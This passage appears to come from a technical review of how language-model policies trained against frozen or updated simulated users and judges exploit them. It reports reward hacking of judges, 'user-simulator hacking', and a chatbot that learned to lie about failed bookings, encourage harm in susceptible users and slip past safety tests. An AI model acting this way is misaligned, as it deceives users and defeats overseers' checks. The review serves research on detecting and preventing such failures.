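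$$r_t=\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid h_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid h_{t-1})$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer and $h_t$ is the history up to turn $t$. A separate reward measures how much the final answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Wang et al. report higher accuracy than strong baselines, with less training data, on tasks like and unlike those used in training. *A²TGPO* (2026) refines the idea by comparing a turn's gain only with gains at the same turn number for the same question. It outperformed other training methods on seven question-answering benchmarks with three base models.

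Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, train assistants that help simulated users, write code with them and operate software tools. Their reward doesn't use the correct answer at all. It measures how much a reply changes what the policy does next:

$$r_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w_k\mid h_t,o_t,w_{<k})}{\pi_\theta(w_k\mid h_t,\varnothing,w_{<k})}$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_L$ are the tokens of the policy's next action, $o_t$ is the reply, and $\varnothing$ is the placeholder "No information found." Suppose the policy asks which day a user wants to fly, gets the reply "Friday" and searches for Friday flights. If the reply makes the tokens of that search three times as likely on average, the reward is $\log 3\approx1.1$. The reward would be the same if the user had said "Thursday" by mistake and the policy had searched for Thursday flights.

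| | CIGAsk | IGPO | InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Clarifying ambiguous questions about company accounts | Searching for an answer | Helping users, coding and using tools |
| Text that is scored | The correct answer | The correct answer | The policy's next action |
| Comparison | With and without the user's reply | After this turn and after the last one | With the reply and with a placeholder |
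| Scorer | Frozen starting copy | Current policy | Current policy |

These differences make it hard to compare the good results with Li and colleagues' bad one. CIGAsk must also teach the policy when not to ask, because most of its queries are clear, and a noisy score could easily upset the balance between asking and not asking. IGPO credits everything in a turn, including the policy's own reasoning, whereas CIGAsk isolates the user's reply.

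For InfoPO, using the current policy as the scorer is part of the idea. Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, a measure of how far the reply determines what the policy does. A frozen copy would measure this for a policy that is no longer in use. However, the proof compares the policy's behaviour after a reply with its average behaviour over all possible replies, while training compares it with behaviour after the placeholder. Ignoring the averaging over tokens, the expected reward in training is actually

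$$I(O_t;A_{t+1}\mid h_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\varnothing)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, $\bar\pi$ is the policy's average behaviour over replies and $\pi_\varnothing$ its behaviour after the placeholder. The second term grows if the policy starts to react differently to the placeholder. The reward can then drift upwards even though users' replies matter no more than before.

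InfoPO limits the harm from such drift by giving the information reward the most weight when all five rollouts for a task have the same outcome, and less as the outcomes differ. Early in training, between 31% and 81% of the groups of five rollouts had the same outcome throughout, depending on the model and tasks, and these groups would have provided no training signal under ordinary GRPO.

With this weighting, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 42.6% of the collaborative coding tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best other reinforcement learning method. Its average score across all the tasks was 0.455, compared with 0.410 for the best other method. With a constant weight on the information reward, the average fell to 0.400, and the policy asked more vague, open-ended questions. With the information reward alone, the average was 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267.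 So the policy's own score helped when it filled gaps in the outcome reward, but worked poorly by itself. All these variants used the current policy as scorer, so we can't tell from them whether a frozen one would have done better or worse.

InfoPO's user simulator was a separate, fixed model, GPT-4o-mini. When the stronger GPT-4.1 played the user at test time, average scores were slightly higher on all three groups of tasks.

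### Self-play with a frozen partner and with a live one

Researchers use the term "self-play" even when a model trains with a frozen copy of itself rather than its current version. For example, in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) start an assistant and a simulated user from the same model, Gemma 2 9B, but train only the assistant.

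The assistant can answer an ambiguous question directly, cover several interpretations or ask for clarification. The simulated user, who knows the intended meaning, reads the assistant's reply and writes the final answer. The reward is

$$R=\text{F1}-\alpha\,n_{\text{questions}}-\beta\,n_{\text{words}}$$

with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The prompt states the prices $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the assistant can learn to ask less when questions are expensive. In each of three rounds, the researchers sample many conversations, find the sequence of actions with the best average reward across the possible meanings, and fine-tune the assistant on the best examples of it.

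On ambiguous questions from PACIFIC, the dataset that CIGAsk also uses, the trained assistant reached an F1 of 65.7 while asking for clarification in 43% of conversations. The untrained model scored 62.7 when it had to ask every time and 52.3 when it always answered directly. Fixing the user matters here because the user writes the text that is scored. If the user had been trained too, it could have learned to answer from its own knowledge, raising the reward without any better help from the assistant. Berant and colleagues also discarded conversations in which the user ignored the assistant's answer. Results were similar with a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, as the user.

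In an older experiment, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used the current model on both sides. They had GPT-3.5 play the negotiation game from *Deal or No Deal?* against itself. After every 500 games, they fine-tuned the model on the dialogues from either side that scored above average. Unlike Self-Disagreement, this method rewards both roles, so it carries the same risk as other co-training that the two sides will develop a private code.

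They then had people play with the model, collecting 1,175 dialogues. In the original game, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. In a cooperative version, where both players receive the sum of their points, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with itself and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people, though the score with people began to fall before the tenth round. People could evidently still follow the model's language. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt too closely to itself, or that stronger language models are less prone to this.

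The model learned fairly basic skills. Before training, it often broke the rules or invented items, and it reached a deal in 6.8% of games with itself. Training raised that to 96.4% in the original game, and the trained model reached a deal in 76.5% of games with people. When games with people ended in a deal, the scores did not improve over the rounds. In a strictly competitive version, the model reached more deals with itself but did no better against GPT-4. These results show that training one model on both sides can teach skills that work with people, but give little evidence that it teaches better bargaining.

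### The comparison that would decide between masking and freezing

Li and colleagues' ablation changed only the scorer's weights, but it used a single seed. The closest comparison for a partner that speaks is another of Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments, in which a fixed larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the objections for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy after a challenge rose by 5.1 points over nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 when Qwen3-8B wrote its own objections. The confidence intervals overlap, and the test favoured the model trained on its own objections, because each model was tested on objections it wrote itself. A partner that is updated with the policy may therefore be little better than a fixed one. But the two objectors also differed in size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of freezing.

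A direct test would run Self-Disagreement in pairs, with the same questions, prompts, reward and random seed. The current weights would write the objections in one run of each pair, and the starting weights would write them in the other. Both runs would mask the objections from the loss. The researchers would then test all the trained models on one fixed set of first answers and objections from held-out challengers.

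If the runs with current weights did better, especially late in training, that would support using a partner that matches the policy. If the frozen runs did as well, freezing would be the safer choice because it rules out drift in the objector. Freezing might need only modest extra computing resources, since Self-Disagreement already uses a frozen reference model for its KL penalty, though that model would now also have to write objections. The test would need many pairs, as the difference could be under one point. Saving objections throughout each run and giving them to the starting model would also show whether the objector with current weights had become easier to resist.

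## Where a fixed partner falls short: simulated users that can be steered

Freezing a simulated user fixes how it responds to any given conversation, but the policy writes half of that conversation. Training can therefore change which conversations take place, and it favours those where the user happens to give something away.

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated shopper accepts a refund in store credit, contrary to its instructions. If the reward depended on settling the case, the policy would learn to offer store credit even without a plan to exploit the shopper, because GRPO would reinforce the rollouts that happened to include the offer.

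Such lapses are common. Mehri and colleagues found that the simulators they tested failed on 10% to 40% of the parts of their assigned goals. In about 50 conversations reviewed by hand, with two small open models playing the user, 33% of the failures came from forgetting or confusing part of the goal, and 23% from contradicting it.

### How much a fixed user can give away

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive an upper limit on how far a policy's average reward with a simulated user can differ from its reward with real ones:

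$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here $H$ is the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's replies at turn $i$ differ in probability from a real user's. Early differences count for more because they affect the rest of the conversation. If $\delta_i$ is 0.1 at each of five turns, meaning about one reply in twenty differs, the sum is 1.5. For a task whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, that allows any possible gap, so the formula doesn't help estimate the real gap.

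The formula holds for one policy at a time, and $\delta_i$ is an average over that policy's conversations. As the policy changes during training, it can steer toward conversations where the simulator is less realistic. The gap can then grow even though the simulator's weights stay fixed.

A predictable simulator is easier to steer. Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the top-scoring choice almost certain. As a simplified example, suppose a simulated user either drops a hint or doesn't. The hint's score is 0.5 below the alternative's after a neutral question and 0.5 above it after a leading question.

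| Temperature | Chance of a hint after a neutral question | Chance of a hint after a leading question |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

At the low temperature, a slight change of wording decides whether the hint appears, and a few rollouts are enough to show the pattern. At the high temperature, random variation often hides this effect, and the leading question fails more than a third of the time. But a predictable user also makes honest skills easier to learn, because a clear question gets a useful answer more reliably.

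### Two temperatures, one simulator

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested the effect of temperature directly. They trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and change records in a database, for instance to book a trip within a company's travel rules. The reward depended on how close the database came to a target state, with a penalty for breaking a rule, and did not depend on the user's approval.

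For this experiment, they trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same subset of tasks, without the initial fine-tuning they used elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both runs, at a temperature of 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. They tested both policies at intervals on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the user. GPT-4.1 was not used in training.

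The policy trained at 0.1 earned a higher reward throughout training than the one trained at 1.0, and its reward levelled off sooner. Its test scores with DeepSeek also stayed high, but with GPT-4.1 they rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they dropped sharply after peaking at around step 600 to 700. The scores of the policy trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the other policy.

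Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They think the model in the low-temperature run learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek but stopped working when GPT-4.1 played the user.

The higher training reward is weak evidence for that, because predictable users may be easier to serve. Changing the user can shift an agent's score a lot without any training. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced each sentence of a simulated user's replies with an "inaudible" marker 40% of the time, and an untrained 4-billion-parameter model's success on the τ²-Bench retail tasks fell from 46.7% to 32.0%. In *MIMESIS*, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users but in 82% to 84% of those where leading models played the user.

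The later decline with GPT-4.1 shows more clearly that the policy had become specialised to its training partner. Training with easy users might explain why a policy learns less, but not why it gets worse at something it could already do with GPT-4.1 while its scores with DeepSeek hold up.

The policy could also specialise without extracting hints. A user that always responds in much the same way gives it little practice with anything else, and hundreds of further updates could erode its ability to handle other replies. The analysis relies on the score curves, which can't distinguish this from hacking. A useful test would be to run both policies with the same simulator at the same temperature and count the facts the user volunteers. If the low-temperature policy received more, that would support the hacking explanation.

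The comparison also appears to rest on one run at each temperature, and such patterns can be unstable. In an exploratory study, Bao and colleagues trained policies using two sizes of the same open model as the simulated user. After four passes through the training data, each policy was ahead with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

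Zeng and colleagues' best agent solved 79.5% of the τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both tests, so some of the gain might not carry over to other users.

### Finding the users who can be influenced

An earlier experiment shows more directly what a policy can learn when the simulated user's approval is the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been through safety training, in four simulated settings.

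| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful and welcomes support | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the plan |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | To leave out the risks, making the harmful choice more likely |
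| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the chatbot's messages as the user would, except in the action-advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, picked the best- and worst-rated ones, and trained the chatbot to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst. Before training, the chatbot behaved well apart from some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

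The action-advice setting is the clearest case of steering through the conversation. Simulated users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later messages more highly. The chatbot could therefore raise its reward by changing what the user decided to do.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible. The chatbot could read notes from earlier conversations that described the user, for example as gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. In further tests with half the users susceptible, it could also identify them from subtle differences in their first message, or from their reply to its first response, though sometimes less accurately.

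Standard tests didn't detect this. After training with 2% susceptible users, the chatbot's scores fell slightly, from 0.14 to 0.13 and from 0.31 to 0.30 on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and from 0.12 to 0.10 on a test of toxic language. Lower scores are better. The tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

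The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried four versions of this filter, and filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. It advised one user, who had mentioned a worry about subtitles, to hold off on buying a film festival pass. This is harder to recognise as manipulation, so the filter missed more of it. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

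The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk in training models to be truthful, which can inadvertently reward subtler deception.

These results show that a policy can find a weakness in a fixed partner, even a rare one. They don't show how often real users have such weaknesses, because Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward the harmful replies, and no real users took part. They also don't show that the chatbot planned its manipulation. When the researchers let the trained models reason privately before answering, they found some signs of strategy, but the models mostly justified whatever training had rewarded.

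### Varying the users

Zeng and colleagues recommend more varied simulators, and their high-temperature run supports this. But a higher temperature only varies how one model responds, and the model being trained can still exploit any habits that persist despite the extra randomness. Zeng and colleagues also suggest using several different models as users, although a fixed pool of three brought little improvement in the IB-RL experiments.

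Variety among simulated users also helps less if the policy can tell which user it is talking to. Suppose a manipulative reply raises the reward by 0.5 with the 2% of users who are susceptible and lowers it by 0.5 with everyone else. A policy that can't tell them apart loses 0.48 on average by using it, so training discourages it. A policy that can tell them apart uses it only on the 2% and gains 0.01 on average, a small incentive that nothing in the reward offsets.

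Even a varied audience may share a weakness. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, and the models learned from the messages that most of the audience preferred. The study used five measures of harm, such as the rate of false claims about a product, and harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. Disinformation appeared in 1.7% of the Qwen model's social media posts before training and in as many as 4.8% afterward, while the Llama model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

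Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost the same rate as the simulated audience (55.9%). The gain in persuasiveness was therefore not specific to the simulator, and a test with a held-out audience would have counted it as a real skill. Much of the gain may have been real skill, since the share of this model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. But if a false claim persuades both people and simulators, testing with other partners won't reveal that it is false.

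### Limiting what the user reveals

Stricter instructions can stop a simulated user from volunteering information, as the rule against stating amounts did for CIGAsk. But simulators don't follow such instructions reliably. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the user for the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 customer-service tasks. Every simulator was told to withhold each piece of information until the agent asked for it. Revealing information too soon was still the most common violation, with 480 cases in 2,618 conversations. For example, one simulated caller opened by giving a name and phone number.

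In successful conversations where the user revealed too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average and asked slightly fewer questions. This agent wasn't being trained, so it hadn't learned to draw the information out. But a policy trained with these users would earn full reward for conversations where it barely had to ask anything. Jain and Sandhu didn't test whether such training makes a policy worse at asking questions.

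Reminding the simulator of its task helps somewhat. Mehri and colleagues had a model track which parts of the user's goal were complete and showed the record to the simulator before each reply. This improved adherence to the goal by up to 5.4 percentage points. Training the simulator to track its own progress increased the gain to as much as 14.1 points. Failure rates started as high as 40%, so a policy could still find many lapses.

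Making users less informative also has a drawback. Bao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with simulated users whose sentences were dropped 40% of the time.

| Training | Success with complete replies | Success with 40% of sentences missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| With complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| With 40% of sentences missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Training with the less informative users didn't help even with those users. Removing sentences from replies is a harsher restriction than a rule against volunteering facts, since it also removes answers to questions the policy asked. But the result suggests that withholding information isn't enough to teach a policy to seek it. On a second benchmark, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a gap, but success barely changed.

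### Rewarding the outcome instead of approval

If the reward depends on the result of the task, pleasing the user no longer increases the reward in itself. In the booking setting, a program that checked whether the reservation existed would give no reward for a false confirmation, which removes the most direct incentive to deceive the user.

Basing the reward on the final result doesn't stop the policy from using the simulated user to reach the right one. Zeng and colleagues based the reward on the final database and still saw their low-temperature policy decline with GPT-4.1. The final result is also a poor measure of whether the user gave too much away. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, success was 52 percentage points lower on average when the user strayed from its goal, but only 4 points lower when it revealed information too soon. A reward based on success would therefore expose the first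 fault much more readily than the second.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues also rewarded only the final result, in a task where the policy helps a simulated user edit a document. The simulated user could see the target document. They report that ordinary prompted simulators tend to accept bad edits or leak the answer. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 32.2 for similarity to the target document before training, 26.1 after training with a prompted simulator, and 34.6 after training with a simulator fine-tuned to behave more like a person.

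They attribute the difference to the policy exploiting the more lenient user, but they don't measure how often it did so. The prompted simulator worked well on a math tutoring task, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, compared with 91.5% for the fine-tuned simulator. The fine-tuning dialogues came from a larger language model playing the user, so the better simulator had learned to imitate that model's imitation of a person.

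Many conversations have no result that a program can check. A database can show whether a flight was booked, but not whether someone got good advice about a drug habit. Training on such conversations has to rely on the user's reaction or a judge's opinion.

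## Where a fixed partner falls short: judges under long training

A frozen judge has the same weakness as a simulated user that can be steered, because the policy has the whole training run to find the judge's mistakes. The danger grows once the policy is better at the task than the judge, which then has to assess solutions it couldn't have written. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model's verdicts as the reward.

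In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems to judge the next generation during training. They also suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

### A judge weaker than the policy

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

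In the single-player version, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of votes in the policy's favour. The researchers had the true answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run where the true answers supplied the reward.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues compute the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth:

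$$\text{MCC}=\frac{A_cR_w-A_wR_c}{\sqrt{(A_c+R_c)(A_w+R_w)(A_c+A_w)(R_c+R_w)}}$$

$A_c$ and $A_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and $R_c$ and $R_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance.

In an invented example, a policy writes 100 solutions early in training and 100 late in training, and 70 are correct each time.

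| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

The reward rises by a third, although the policy solves no more problems. The judge's accuracy still looks respectable, but a judge that accepted everything would score 70%, so the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows the judge's failure more clearly.

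The judge's weights never change, so a fall in its MCC must come from the solutions it reads. Kenton and colleagues use such a fall as their measure of reward hacking. MCC could also fall without reward hacking, since a better policy may make mistakes that are harder to spot. But that doesn't fully explain cases where the reward rises while the policy's accuracy falls.

In the single-player runs, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily and accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

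The tricks also worked on problems outside the training set, so the reward rose there too. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### How an adversary helps a judge that never changes

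In the debate version, the same policy plays two roles under different prompts. It writes a solution as the generator, then argues as the critic that the solution is wrong. The judge reads the solution and the critique before voting. If the generator earns $r$, the critic earns $1-r$. The policy is trained in both roles, unlike in Self-Disagreement, where the objections earn no reward.

Write $v(y)$ for the share of votes that solution $y$ receives without a critic, and $v(y,c)$ for its share after critique $c$. Single-player training looks for the solution with the highest $v(y)$. Debate looks for the solution that does best against the most damaging critique:

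$$\max_y\,\min_c\,v(y,c)$$

The judge still has blind spots, but the critic gains by pointing out flaws the judge would have missed. This helps only if criticism lowers support for wrong solutions more than for correct ones, as these invented vote shares illustrate.

| Solution | No critic | Critic that finds real flaws | Critic that overwhelms the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
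| Wrong but persuasive | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Training favours the wrong solution without a critic, but favours the correct one when a critic finds real flaws. If the critic can defeat any solution, the generator has no incentive to produce the correct one.

In the experiment, debate kept the MCC stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was .747 with debate, .726 in the single-player runs and .773 with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

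$$\frac{0.747-0.726}{0.773-0.726}\approx0.45$$

The stability matters more than the two extra percentage points because, on tasks without true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right time.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The evidence comes from three single-player runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts for the critic, and only one run on true answers. Debate also used a quarter of the single-player learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator, so some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower changes to the policy. A single-player run with equally small updates would show how much. Slower learning is less likely to explain debate's higher peak, or why its accuracy held steady after levelling off about 40% of the way through training.

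Kenton and colleagues also paired generators and critics from different points in training. Both improved early in training and later seemed to plateau, without clear signs of cycling.

The critic apparently has to learn along with the generator. In preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than the single-player version, so the frozen judge became more reliable only when the critic was trained too. However, Kenton and colleagues cite work that selected the best of many sampled debates instead of training the models. In that work, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

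Two changes to the single-player version also failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Asking the policy for short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell sharply after the peak.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. This resembles the last column of the invented example.

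The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. They think training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limit, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to announce catastrophic flaws, though it also pointed out steps that the generator had skipped. It learned the same adversarial behaviour whether it was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution as strongly as possible, because training rewarded only rejections.

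Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a one-sided critic in principle because only the generator's first answer matters after training. They care less about whether the critic is honest than whether it improves that answer, but they concede that the critic's tricks don't inspire confidence.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a less encouraging result from a concurrent debate experiment, in which another team also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections, and judge hacking got worse.

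In the concurrent experiment, the policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which could already solve most problems in the easier dataset, and the judge could already recognise most correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained had more to learn in both roles, and they updated all its weights.

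Problem difficulty could matter a great deal. If most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to find, so it gains more from learning to attack correct work. But the experiments also used different models and rules, so comparing them can't show which difference was decisive. Together they suggest that a generator can keep improving while the judge's verdicts get worse, as long as correct solutions still tend to score higher than wrong ones.

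### How weak the judge can be

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They compared the single-player version, debate with one critique, and debate in which the generator could also reply to the critique.

The judge's MCC stayed most stable in the version with a reply, followed by the version with one critique and then the single-player version. Accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with one critique. The extra reply did not help the normal judge.

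The extra turn improved the results, but the debates did not become more honest, and neither side learned the behaviour the researchers had hoped for. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator replied with accusations and capital letters.

The 2026 paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested debate without training, suggests that debate can help only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't. It finds that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the opening argument. The judge's general ability didn't predict which pairs would benefit.

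The judge must also use what the critic knows. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that some of the judges that didn't benefit summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar obstacle when they trained a critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing that itself, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict, and either problem would limit how much a better critic could help.

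### Updating the scorer as the policy changes

The alternative is to let the scorer learn during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compares frozen and updated scorers in otherwise matched runs. The scorer is a small classifier, called a discriminator, that learns to distinguish example answers from the policy's. Although the title refers to imitating humans, the example answers in these runs came from GPT-5.1.

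The discriminator uses eight measurements of an answer instead of reading the text directly: its length, another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and the shares of five topics. The policy's reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is one of the examples. The frozen discriminator learns only before reinforcement learning starts, while the updated one keeps learning from the policy's recent answers together with the initial data.

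A single 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy answered both adults and children, with a separate discriminator for each audience. Some runs started from the ordinary chat model, and others from a version already fine-tuned on the examples.

| Starting model and discriminator | Length distance, adults / children | AUC, adults / children | Wins against the original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, frozen | .463 / .482 | .094 / .057 | 58.1% |
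| Fine-tuned, updated | .085 / .065 | .546 / .533 | 85.8% |
| Chat model, frozen | .045 / .026 | .567 / .657 | 67.0% |
| Chat model, updated | .050 / .019 | .647 / .722 | 72.1% |

Length distance measures how far the lengths of the policy's answers are from those of the examples, in units of 2,048 tokens, so .463 is about 950 tokens. AUC is the chance that the discriminator ranks a random example above a random answer from the policy. A value of .5 means the discriminator does no better than chance, and a value near zero means it almost always ranks the policy's answer higher.

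With the fine-tuned model and the frozen discriminator, answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the examples averaged 532. The discriminator's formula shows why. With $\ell$ for the length divided by 2,048, the length terms for adults add

$$2.57\,\ell+2.75\,\ell^2$$

to the log-odds that an answer is an example. Growing from 574 tokens to 1,480 adds about 2.4, which multiplies the odds by more than ten. The formula also contains terms that combine length with other measurements, so the full effect varies from answer to answer.

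Updating the discriminator kept the average length near 648 tokens. A separate model rated the resulting policy's answers above those of the policy trained with a frozen discriminator in 84.2% of direct comparisons, not counting ties.

Freezing doesn't always fail this way. In the runs that started from the chat model, answers stayed close to the examples in length under either discriminator, and the direct comparison between them was inconclusive. One possible reason for the difference is that the fine-tuned model's answers were already very similar to the examples, with an initial AUC of about .52, compared with .83 for the chat model. A discriminator with so little real difference to detect may rely on accidental ones.

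Removing length from the measurements also closed the gap. The fine-tuned model then won 83.7% of comparisons with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with an updated one. Developers who know a scorer's weakness may be able to remove it and keep the scorer frozen. Updating is more useful when they don't know the weakness. Here, though, it could correct only problems that showed up in the eight measurements.

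### What an updated judge learns from

The updated discriminator had a fixed set of examples to compare with the policy's answers. Other methods need a similar outside standard, or the judge may adapt to the policy's mistakes.

In *Cooper*, by Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), that standard is a program that checks mathematical answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a reward model that compares each solution with the correct answer. The reward model was 89.4% accurate on a separate test, but when they froze it, the policy learned to exploit it. The reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and the policy's average accuracy fell from 54.9% before training to 38.9% at the end.

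When the researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, accuracy rose to 58.0%. At each step, an answer-checking program picks out a solution that is almost certainly correct, another model turns it into a wrong one, and the reward model learns to score the correct version higher. But using the program alone as the reward gave 57.5%. The update thus depends on the kind of answer-checking that would make a judge largely unnecessary. It also requires extra computing and a model to write the wrong solutions.

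The idea of retraining the judge is older. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this in rounds at OpenAI, using grade-school math problems with known answers:

1. Train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then hold it fixed.
2. Train a larger prover against that verifier. Under a "helpful" prompt, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. Under a "sneaky" prompt, it earns reward for wrong solutions that do so.
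3. Add the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, and start the next round with both models back at their original weights.

The verifier is therefore frozen within a round but changes between rounds. Its training data include solutions from all earlier rounds, so it trains on old tricks as well as new ones. In later rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find an exploit. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at checking the helpful prover's work, though that prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers.

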